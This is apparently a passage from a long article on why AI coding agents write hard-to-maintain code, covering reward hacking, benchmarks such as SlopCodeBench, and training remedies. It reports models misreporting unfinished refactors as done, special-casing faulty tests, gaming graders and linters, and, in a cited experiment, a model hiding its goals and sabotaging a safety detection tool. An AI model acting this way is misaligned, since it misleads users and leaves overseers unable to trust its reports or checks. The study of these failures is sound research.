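The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. It implemented none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they ran code that had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the refactoring, it said it hadn't. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the work without mentioning the rest.

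Judged by the two questions, this is worse than a shortcut, because the code did not do what he had asked and the passing tests were no evidence that it did. The patch also left two versions of most functions, which is ordinary duplication. A reviewer who saw only the duplication could have mistaken the patch for finished but untidy work.

Greenblatt suspects that training is the main cause. If graders cannot easily tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both, and a model learns to make its work look successful. He does not think the models have a hidden plan, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. Still, he writes that he would call a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

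People who consider current models fairly well aligned interpret the same behaviour more charitably. A model that leaves a refactoring half done may have been unable to finish it, and Greenblatt accepts that his examples mix inability with misalignment. Models also tend to admit omissions as soon as they are asked, which does not fit a strategy of concealment. The comparison with a colleague can also be challenged, because people in large organisations talk up their work too. And since each session starts afresh, a thousand lapses by one model are more like a thousand new recruits making the same beginner's mistake than one employee making it a thousand times. This is only partly reassuring, because recruits learn from correction, whereas a model usually does not carry the correction into its next session.

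Greenblatt gives agents unusually hard tasks and often lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when a developer works closely with the model on typical software tasks. He estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He expected it to last longest where work is hard to check. Maintainability is hard to check, so these forecasts are less reassuring about shortcuts than about missing features.

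Anthropic has since reported progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the model as less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Greenblatt had already given a reason to treat such statements with caution. A fixed set of test tasks becomes easier as models improve, while the behaviour shows up mostly at the limit of what a model can do. Anthropic has since partly addressed this objection. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), its alignment tests now include longer tasks and impossible ones.

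### Taking a shortcut and admitting it

An agent can take a shortcut and still report it honestly. In the integral task, both models special-cased the faulty test but described this differently. Sonnet 3.7 said that all tests passed and listed its special cases among the program's features, as a way of ensuring exact matches. Opus 4 also reported success, but noted that the last test seemed to expect a wrong value and that it had added a special case to get past it. The code was about equally bad for a user who needed that integral, but only Opus 4 plainly warned the user that something was wrong with the test.

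Anthropic then repeated the task with a longer prompt, which asked for a general solution, forbade hard-coded test cases, and told the model to report any incorrect test. Opus 4 kept its correct function and reported the faulty test. It wrongly blamed the error on a mix-up with a related function, when Anthropic had planted the value, but the user would have known which test to look at. Sonnet 3.7 still special-cased the test with the same prompt.

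If an agent discloses a workaround, the team can remove it, schedule the repair or decide to live with it, but the workaround is no easier to maintain. Greenblatt similarly argues that a model that skips part of a task without good reason has misbehaved even if it admits doing so.

A disclosure can also be accurate but easy to miss. Greenblatt once had a model merge several attempts at the same task, one of which blatantly cheated. A close reader could have discovered this from the model's summary, but the summary did not flag the problem, and he wasted time on the merged version. When he asked, the model immediately said that there had been cheating. It also matters where the disclosure appears, because a note in the agent's final message reaches the person who made the request, while a comment in the code also reaches whoever edits that line two years later.

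Even an honest agent may leave ordinary shortcuts out of its report, because it can report only what it has recognised. If it added a new function because its search missed an existing one, its report may be sincere and still omit the duplication. A false claim to have finished is therefore a better sign of dishonesty than failing to mention duplicated code.

### How often models hack their checks

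To measure hacking in the Claude 4 models, Anthropic chose programming problems on which Sonnet 3.7 had tended to game the tests. It checked the solutions with a classifier (an automatic monitor that looks for hacks) and with hidden tests. It also gave the models impossible tasks like the integral one, with and without the longer prompt.

| Model | Tempting problems, classifier | Tempting problems, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, plain request | Impossible tasks, prompt against hacking |
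|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% |

Anthropic first published the last figure for Opus 4 as 5%, then corrected it. The prompt helped both newer models a great deal but did not help Sonnet 3.7. The fall in the first two columns is probably larger than the general improvement, since Anthropic chose those problems because Sonnet 3.7 had failed on them.

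The classifier and the hidden tests also disagree, in different directions for different models, which is understandable because they measure different things. Hidden tests run the code on new inputs, so they can fail code with honest bugs and miss a special case that affects only the visible test. A classifier looks for signs of how the code got the tests to pass. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that makes hacking easy, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks, and that hidden tests added very little. Ambiguous cases depend on what the user requested, so no detector can settle them when the request is unclear.

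Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models from several companies in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In two of the coding settings, a model had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect unit test, or it could withdraw. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed every test, including the incorrect one. All the leading models they tested exploited at least some of the settings, with Grok 4 doing so most often and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 least often. Letting models opt out or telling them not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

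Four openly available models all hacked more often after further reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this may reflect ability more than inclination, because the earlier versions had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and so may have been unable to exploit them.

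Newer models have since replaced most of those. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published reward hacking rates for current models across 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a 4.1% rate matters for an agent that works all day, since an agent with 25 opportunities to reward hack would exploit about one of them on average.

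Rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because each benchmark counts different acts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks where the available shortcuts included skipping verification steps and tampering with the evaluation functions. Rewriting the grader doesn't give the user what they wanted, but an agent that skips a verification step and still gets the right answer does, even though it has disobeyed.

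None of these rates measures code quality. A model could score zero on all of them and still copy functions instead of reusing them. Anthropic's recent system cards cover quality separately. The card for Fable 5.1 puts reward hacking in the alignment chapter and FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, in the capabilities chapter. According to Digital Applied (2026), FrontierCode gives an agent a repository and an issue, then grades the patch with hidden tests, a rubric and checks for known bad patterns. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on its hardest problems. This score separates quality from hacking but combines it with correctness, so a low score could mean the code is broken, badly built or both.

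### Different faults, different remedies

The distinction matters in practice because a developer who finds a hack should repair the check, which in the shop means testing a second order amount. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic reduced the openings for hacks in its training tasks, matched the instructions to what the tasks rewarded, and made the reward harder to game. In a later post on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and acknowledged that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

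Repairing the tests would not remove the duplicated discount rule, because the tests were already correct. Somebody has to extend the standard beyond passing tests, for example by measuring duplication, having a reviewer judge the structure, or telling the agent to reuse existing code.

The distinction also limits what research on reward hacking can establish about shortcuts. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to hide its goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misaligned behaviour. *supervised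 finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar but less far-reaching change, in which training a model on hacks that did minor harm made it hack much more on tasks where the harm was serious.

In both experiments, the models learned to exploit how they were scored. Neither experiment trained a model on code that worked but was repetitive or tangled. Anthropic's experiment suggests that such training would do less damage. When the training instructions presented the hacks as allowed, the wider misconduct fell sharply, and the proposed explanation is that the model no longer associated hacking with wrongdoing. Few people regard duplicating a function as wrongdoing, so if that explanation is right, there is little reason to expect a model that learns to duplicate code to also learn to deceive, but only an experiment with ordinary shortcuts could settle the question.

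## Why coding models take shortcuts, and what reduces them

Developers and researchers have proposed several reasons why models write code that works but is hard to maintain. More than one may be right, and each makes a prediction that an experiment can check:

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't find the code it could reuse | Agents reuse the functions they have read |
| The prompt doesn't ask for quality | Asking for it makes the code cleaner and keeps it clean |
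| The training data contains untidy code | Further training on clean examples helps |
| Training rewards only passing tests | Rewarding quality as well helps |
| In training, the model never has to maintain what it wrote | Training on long projects helps |

### Finding the code to reuse

An agent can't reuse a function it doesn't know about. To find out how much duplication this explains, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, generated 75 series of five tasks in existing Python libraries. Each task's reference solution calls existing functions, some from the library and, from the second task on, some that the agent wrote earlier in the series. The researchers tested four models, each in two agent programs, and recorded which of these functions the agents read and which their code called.

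The task descriptions listed functions that the agents had written earlier. In every set-up, the agents opened at least 98.9% of these functions but left between 14% and 33% unused. Viewing a single line counted as reading a function, so some of the reading may have been cursory, but the agents had been told that the functions existed.

Agents had trouble finding library functions. The share they read fell from 83.6% in the first task to 35.4% in the fifth, and they were more likely to reuse a function they had read.

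Ma and colleagues then varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30.0% of its own functions. Reuse rose to 67.8% when the model was given a list of the functions' names and what they did, but was only 29.2% when it was given the complete source code. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the encouragement may explain some of the increase. But with the list, the model also explored less, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

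The share of series containing code that rebuilt most of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because the share can never go down, and a constant 13.8% risk in each task would bring it to about 52%. Better evidence is that the agents' reuse of their own functions fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the last.

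### Asking for better code

*SlopCodeBench*, the benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, compares three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a program that fully met the specification. An "anti-slop" prompt also told the agent to avoid faults such as very large functions, long `if`/`else` chains, abnormal defensive checks and trivial wrappers. A "plan-first" prompt listed many of the same faults and told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

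The resulting code gets two scores, erosion and verbosity, and lower is better for both. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complex functions, and verbosity is the share of its lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
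| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, averaged over whole runs. The abstract of *SlopCodeBench* gives both reductions as "up to a third", which is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. The 62.3% figure in the paper's body refers to erosion at the start of a run.

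Even with these prompts, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, about as fast as with the plain prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. Not asking for quality therefore explains some of the code's untidiness, but little of why it gets worse.

The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. Correctness fell by 2.3 points according to the summary of the results, but the table shows a drop of 2.4 points for the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 for plan-first. On 196 checkpoints, 2.4 points is about five. Most of that loss came from GPT-5.5, which went from 29 fully passed checkpoints to 18, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost none. Three models are too few to establish how much such a prompt usually reduces correctness.

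A second experiment found no benefit from asking for quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and re-tested ten techniques, including an instruction naming the quality the code should have. When each model had a single attempt, this instruction made the code 9% to 14% longer, and automatic checkers found 4.0 to 7.1 more maintainability problems per thousand lines on all four models.

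The two results are compatible. Kadam's benchmark tasks already asked for qualities such as readable names or a maximum length, so the instruction only added to that request. The anti-slop prompt named specific faults, several of which are close to what the erosion and verbosity metrics measure. Naming faults may work better than asking for quality in general, but some of the improvement may come from the agent following a list that resembles the scoring rules.

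### Spending more attempts

Many techniques for improving code call the model several times, for example to draft, criticise and revise a solution. Papers often compare such a technique with a single answer, so an improvement could come from the extra attempts alone. Kadam therefore gave every technique the same number of calls to the model and compared each one with a simple alternative, best-of-n. With four calls, best-of-n generates four solutions, discards those that fail the example tests, and keeps the one in which automatic checkers find the fewest problems.

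The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B, one of two models that Kadam also tried training further. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the rating on a five-point scale. HumanEval+ is an older set of short programming problems. The contest problems date from after July 1, 2026, so the models cannot have seen them in training.

| Technique | Problems per 1,000 lines | Rating | HumanEval+ solved | New contest problems solved |
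|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 4.03 | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Planning first | 23.6 | 4.03 | 85.6% | 30.6% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 24.6 | 4.21 | 85.0% | 26.2% |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 4.16 | 92.3% | 28.8% |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 20.1 | 4.16 | 86.4% | 28.9% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
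| Feeding back checker reports | 10.2 | 3.94 | 86.1% | 28.5% |
| Training on clean examples | 16.7 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

All the techniques reduce the number of problems compared with a single answer. But picking the best of four answers does better than instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer or retrieval. Much of the techniques' benefit therefore comes from having more attempts. The same pattern held on measures that the checkers did not influence.

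Feeding checker reports back to the model removed 61% to 64% of the problems on every model, but didn't make the code better in the judge's view. The judge rated it lower than code from best of four on all four models. The human raters saw little difference among the techniques, with average scores within 0.19 points of best of four.

The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, the checker loop lowered the share of problems solved by up to 9.9 percentage points compared with a single answer. On the new contest problems, no technique changed the share by more than the margin of error, about six points. HumanEval+ problems have probably appeared in training data, and models that already solve 96% of them have little room to do better, so Kadam does not treat the losses there as typical.

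Results on longer tasks are more concerning. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of work in whole repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks in a single run. With planning, self-criticism, retrieval or checker reports, it solved 66.2% to 68.5%.

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By simple comparison, 51 of them improved on a single answer, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and chance could produce one or two such wins. The re-test's maintainability scores include programs that fail their tests, so a technique that produced short, broken programs could still score well.

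### Learning from untidy code

If models learn to write untidy code from human-written code, training them on cleaner examples should weaken the habit. Kadam trained two Gemma models on solutions that passed their tests and in which a code checker found no problems. Their code had 12% to 13% fewer problems per thousand lines than code from the same models without this training, when both versions generated four solutions and kept the best one.

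Examples therefore influence style, though this doesn't prove that untidy examples caused the habit. Imitation also doesn't easily explain the amount of duplication. In *SlopCodeBench*, the agents' programs were more than twice as verbose as the human-written repositories they were compared with, although models are also trained on a lot of code that nobody maintains.

Training data could become more influential if AI-written code makes up a larger share of it, because future models may then learn that code's style before any reinforcement learning begins. The same code would also provide plenty of examples of what to train models to avoid.

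### Rewards for code that runs

Some programmers blame the reward. They argue that early GPT-4 wrote clear code that often didn't work, while models from 2025 onwards write code that works but is full of unnecessary checks. Their example is breadth-first search, a method for finding how many steps separate each point in a network from a set of starting points. It visits the nearest points first. These shortened samples imitate the two styles and are not recorded output:

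```python
# early style: easy to follow, but the last line crashes
def steps_from(network, starts):
    steps = [-1] * len(network)
    queue = list(starts)
    for point in starts:
        steps[point] = 0
    for point in queue:
        for nxt in network[point]:
            if steps[nxt] == -1:
                steps[nxt] = steps[point] + 1
                queue.append(nxt)
    return steps[target]               # nothing defines "target"
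```

# later style: the same inner loop, with extra checks
    for point in queue:
        links = network[point] if 0 <= point < len(network) else []
        for nxt in links:
            if not 0 <= nxt < len(network):
                continue               # ignore links to missing points
            if steps[nxt] == -1:
                steps[nxt] = steps[point] + 1
                queue.append(nxt)
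            elif steps[nxt] > steps[point] + 1:
                steps[nxt] = steps[point] + 1
```

If the later version has already checked the starting points, every point in the queue is valid, so the first check can never fail. The final branch handles cases where the search finds a shorter route to a point, which cannot happen because the search always reaches a point by a shortest route first. A maintainer has to work this out before deleting the check or the branch. The check for missing points can take effect, but when it does, it hides a fault in the network that a crash would have revealed.

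According to this argument, the early model imitated human code and then learned to please human raters, while later models were rewarded for writing code that ran correctly. A crash lost them the reward, but a redundant check reduced it little or not at all, so it made sense to add checks that might prevent a crash. The two samples illustrate this hypothesis about training but don't prove it. The hypothesis also fits less well when an agent can run its code and fix a crash before submitting, since it then has less need for extra checks.

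Others replied that the problem should be temporary. One predicted that code would become much cleaner once models had to work on their own code over long training tasks, although they might eventually settle on designs that suit teams of AI agents better than human readers. Another expected a remedy sooner, because models could already write useful code reviews and developers could use existing methods to train models on those reviews. On that view, companies had put benchmark scores ahead of clean code.

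The premise about rewards is well supported. *RLPF* (2026) says reinforcement learning for code still focuses mostly on correctness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers reward design for coding agents, notes that pass-or-fail rewards cannot separate better solutions from worse ones.

The claim that models become messier as they improve has less support. Kadam found that, among 13 current models, the ones that solved more contest problems had far fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). But none of the 13 is as old as GPT-4, and ordinary checkers may miss conditions that can never occur. In *SlopCodeBench*, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5 but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. If rewards for passing tests do encourage untidy code, something else in training can outweigh that effect.

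Models may write untidy code because they never have to maintain it. Developers could test this by training one copy of a model on separate tasks and another on series of tasks that build on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* and Ma and colleagues used such series only to evaluate models that were already trained. The decline they found fits this hypothesis, but it could also mean that larger programs are harder to keep tidy. Human projects in *SlopCodeBench* also became more eroded over time, though more slowly.

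### Putting quality into the reward

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about model-written reviews more directly in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash with and without a quality grader.

Without the grader, each attempt at a task earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests or 0 for failing. What counts in training is the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for all attempts at that task:

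advantage = reward − average reward

If two of four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.5, so both passing patches get an advantage of +0.5, even if one is clean and the other is messy.

With the grader, a second model inspects the patches and the repository, runs checks where necessary and ranks the patches that passed. Each gets a weight of at most 1, and the formula for a passing patch becomes:

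new advantage = old advantage × weight ÷ average weight of the passing patches

With invented weights of 1 for the clean patch and 0.5 for the messy one, the average weight is 0.75. The clean patch then gets an advantage of about +0.67 and the messy one +0.33. These still add up to 1, so training favours the clean patch without reducing the total reward for success. When Dong and colleagues reduced the messy patches' advantage without raising the others' to compensate, training became unstable.

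The grader marks patches down for several shortcuts developers complain about, including workarounds that treat only the symptom, redundant fallback code and unnecessary helpers. Consistency with the codebase, which includes reusing existing code, accounts for only 10% of its initial score. Grading a group of attempts takes about ten minutes, so adding the grader to a test run slows the run down.

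After 28 training steps, the model trained with the grader solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, against 50.2% for the model trained on tests alone. That gap overstates the benefit, because the test-only model had solved 58.5% at step 20 and was getting rapidly worse. Claude Opus 5 compared anonymised patches from 30 tasks. Among patches that passed, those from the model trained with the grader had an average win rate of 69.8%.

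This supports the idea that test-only rewards neglect quality and the prediction that model-written reviews could help. But Opus 5 applied the same five criteria as the training grader, so its verdict shows only that the model learned to meet those criteria. Developers might still find the code no easier to change.

Other teams use linters, which are cheaper. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) includes findings from the linter Ruff in its reward, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward based on the linter Pylint with four others, including test results. Kadam rewarded the two Gemma models for code that passed tests with no checker findings. Their code had about a third fewer problems per thousand lines than code from the untrained models using best of four, but its quality ratings changed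 by at most 0.17 points.

### Gaming a quality reward

A model can also learn to exploit a quality score. Kadam's review describes a model that was rewarded for quality alone and learned to produce empty programs or comments, because these contained no code to mark down. The usual protection is to reward quality only when the code also works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends making rewards for secondary goals depend on correct execution where possible.

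That rules out the empty program but not subtler tricks. Suppose a linter penalises any function with more than ten branches, and a model has written one with twelve:

```python
def delivery_price(order):
    if order.kind == "book":
        ...                          # the first six branches
    return delivery_price_2(order)

def delivery_price_2(order):
    ...                              # the other six
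```

Splitting a function at an arbitrary point removes the penalty but doesn't make the program simpler, and a maintainer has to follow the same rules across two functions. A model could also add a comment that silences the linter, or rename the variables in a copied function so that a clone detector misses it. All of these would be reward hacking even in the narrow sense, because the model would earn credit for an improvement it had not made.

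Replacing the linter with a model makes some tricks harder and creates others. Studies in Kadam's review found that model judges changed their scores after superficial edits, such as new variable names or extra comments. Dong and colleagues require their grader to support negative assessments with evidence from the patch, the agent's actions or a test run, which should help. But a model makes many attempts during training, and if a superficial habit reliably raises its score, training will reinforce that habit.

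Developers can check for this by evaluating the finished model with a measure that wasn't used in its training. A user study in Kadam's review shows why an independent measure is needed. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, an automatic code checker.

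## Measuring maintainability from the code itself

Erosion, verbosity and checker findings are static metrics, numbers that a program computes from the text of the code without running it. Much of the research on AI-written code depends on them because they are easy to compute, repeatable, and can be applied to far more code than anyone could read. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that researchers usually inferred maintainability from properties of the code, such as rule violations, rather than from the effort of maintaining it later.

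### The standard metrics

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. A tool counts the decision points, such as each `if` and each loop, and adds one. A function with more paths has more cases to understand and test, but the count ignores how the decisions are arranged:

```python
def price_a(order):
    if order.express:
        return 20
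    if order.abroad:
        return 15
    if order.heavy:
        return 10
    return 5

def price_b(order):
    if order.express:
        if order.abroad:
            if order.heavy:
                return 50
    return 5
```

Both functions have three decisions and a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Cognitive complexity, a later metric, penalizes nesting. An `if` adds 1 to the score at the top level, 2 inside another `if` and 3 inside two, so the first function scores 3 and the second scores 6. Joining the second function's conditions with `and` would lower its score to 2 without changing what it does.

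Halstead volume measures how much code there is to read, based on the total number of operators and operands (N) and the number of different ones (n):

volume = N × log₂ n

The discount rule, `return total - total * 10 / 100`, has eight symbols, seven of them different, which gives a volume of about 22.

The Maintainability Index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity and length into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, use this version, with negative results counted as zero:

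index = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × complexity − 16.2 ln(lines)) ÷ 171

Length affects the score most. Doubling a function's number of lines lowers the score by 6.6 points, while adding one decision lowers it by 0.13, so it would take about 49 extra decisions to have the same effect as doubling the length.

The clone ratio is the share of lines that are part of a code clone. Clone detectors usually ignore very short repeats, and they can miss two functions that do the same job in different ways.

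The shop's 10% discount shows how these metrics can go wrong. The table treats each version as a single file and leaves out import lines.

| Metric | Rule written twice | Shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 3 |
| Total cognitive complexity | 0 | 0 |
| Halstead volume | 45 | 42 |
| Lines of code | 4 | 6 |
| Maintainability Index | 75 | 71 |
| Lines that repeat another line | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

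The shared function makes the discount easier to change, but it also makes the code longer, raises its total complexity and lowers its Maintainability Index. Even in the last row, its advantage is only partial, because the checkout and the invoice now contain the same call. The index also depends on how a tool combines files. If the tool averages the scores of the individual files, the shared version scores higher, 87 to 84. Renaming `discounted` to `f2` would make the code harder to understand without changing any number in the table.

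Metrics can also disagree about the same code. Wakamatsu and colleagues compared four openly available models on the short problems of HumanEval+. Code from the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had the best score based on warnings from the code checker Pylint but the worst Maintainability Index.

### SlopCodeBench: a program that keeps growing

The standard metrics describe a program at one moment, whereas *SlopCodeBench* tracks how the code changes as an agent extends it. It has 36 problems with three to eight checkpoints each, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation.

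The specifications describe only how the program should behave when someone runs it or sends it a request. They don't prescribe functions or files, so the agent has to choose a structure and then work with it. In the code-search problem, the first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python into its search code at the first checkpoint will have to rework that code later.

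The agent sees examples in the specification but never sees the tests. Some tests check the core behaviour that the specification states or shows, others check error handling and less obvious cases, and regression tests recheck the requirements of earlier checkpoints. A strict solve means passing all of them, so one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint can prevent a strict solve at every later one. The benchmark also reports an isolated score, which leaves out the regression tests, and a core score, which uses only the core tests.

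To calculate erosion, the benchmark first gives each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only the last function is above the limit, so erosion is 200 ÷ 246, or 0.81. If the agent splits it into four 25-line functions with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5, erosion falls to 0, whether the agent has separated four distinct jobs or cut the function at arbitrary points. Adding ten more functions like the first one would also lower erosion, to 0.49, without simplifying the 100-line function.

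For verbosity, the benchmark combines clones with lines that match its rules for wasteful code:

verbosity = lines flagged or cloned ÷ all lines

A line that is both flagged by a rule and cloned counts only once towards verbosity. If rules flag 60 lines of a 200-line program, and 40 lines are clones, 20 of which are also flagged, verbosity is (60 + 40 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.40. The rules cover habits of very different importance. One flags a long chain of type checks, while another flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows `a < b < c`.

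#### What happened to the code

The main experiment tested 15 models, all with the plain prompt. GPT-5.5 had the best strict solve rate, at 14.8%, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best core score was 67.3%, from Claude Opus 4.6, so agents often got the main behaviour right but failed on details or earlier requirements.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. Most of the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%.

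One program by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how a function gets this complicated. Its `main` function initially used a standard library to read the options that a user types after the program's name. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with a loop of its own, which looked roughly like this:

```python
while i < len(argv):
    if argv[i] == "--data-dir":
        ...                  # the value is the next word
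    elif argv[i].startswith("--data-dir="):
        ...                  # the value comes after "="
    ...                      # two more branches for each of six options
```

The function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass increased about 18-fold. One helper function could have handled all seven options.

*SlopCodeBench* also applied the same metrics to 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 for agents, twice the repositories' 0.34. Average verbosity was 0.44 for agents, 2.3 times the repositories' 0.19. Hobby projects and projects with more than 10,000 GitHub stars had similar averages, so the agents' averages were higher than those of both groups.

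The comparison of verbosity is somewhat tilted against the agents, because many of the benchmark's rules are based on wasteful code that agents had written. Erosion doesn't have this problem, but an agent's program was a few checkpoints old, while many of the repositories had years of history. This also makes the rates of decline hard to compare. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and 0.005 per sampled commit for the repositories, but a checkpoint and the interval between two sampled commits can represent very different amounts of work.

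#### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes more recent models. Effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Effort | Strict solves | Core solves | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
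| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints, from 29 to 32. Verbosity has improved more, and GPT-6 Astra at its higher effort setting scores below the human average of 0.19. Erosion is still well above the human average of 0.34 in every row. Both models with two effort settings had lower erosion at the higher setting, but cost about three to four times as much.

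The leaderboard's verbosity figures may be unreliable. For GPT-6 Astra at the higher setting, verbosity is 0.16, but a separate column gives the share of lines flagged by rules as 0.83. Verbosity includes all flagged lines, so it can't be lower than that share if both columns follow their published definitions.

### Checking for a particular design

General metrics apply the same formula to every program. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate structural check for each of 21 small C++ projects. Each task gives the agent a natural reason to take a particular shortcut, such as duplicating existing logic. A solution must pass hidden tests of its behaviour and a hidden check of its structure.

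In one task, the agent has to extend a function called `add` to more types of number over three steps. C++ allows several functions with the same name if they take different types, and 17 of the 23 set-ups tested wrote a new one for each type:

```cpp
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
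long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }
```

The structural check rejects this and accepts a template, which is a single definition that the compiler adapts to each type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

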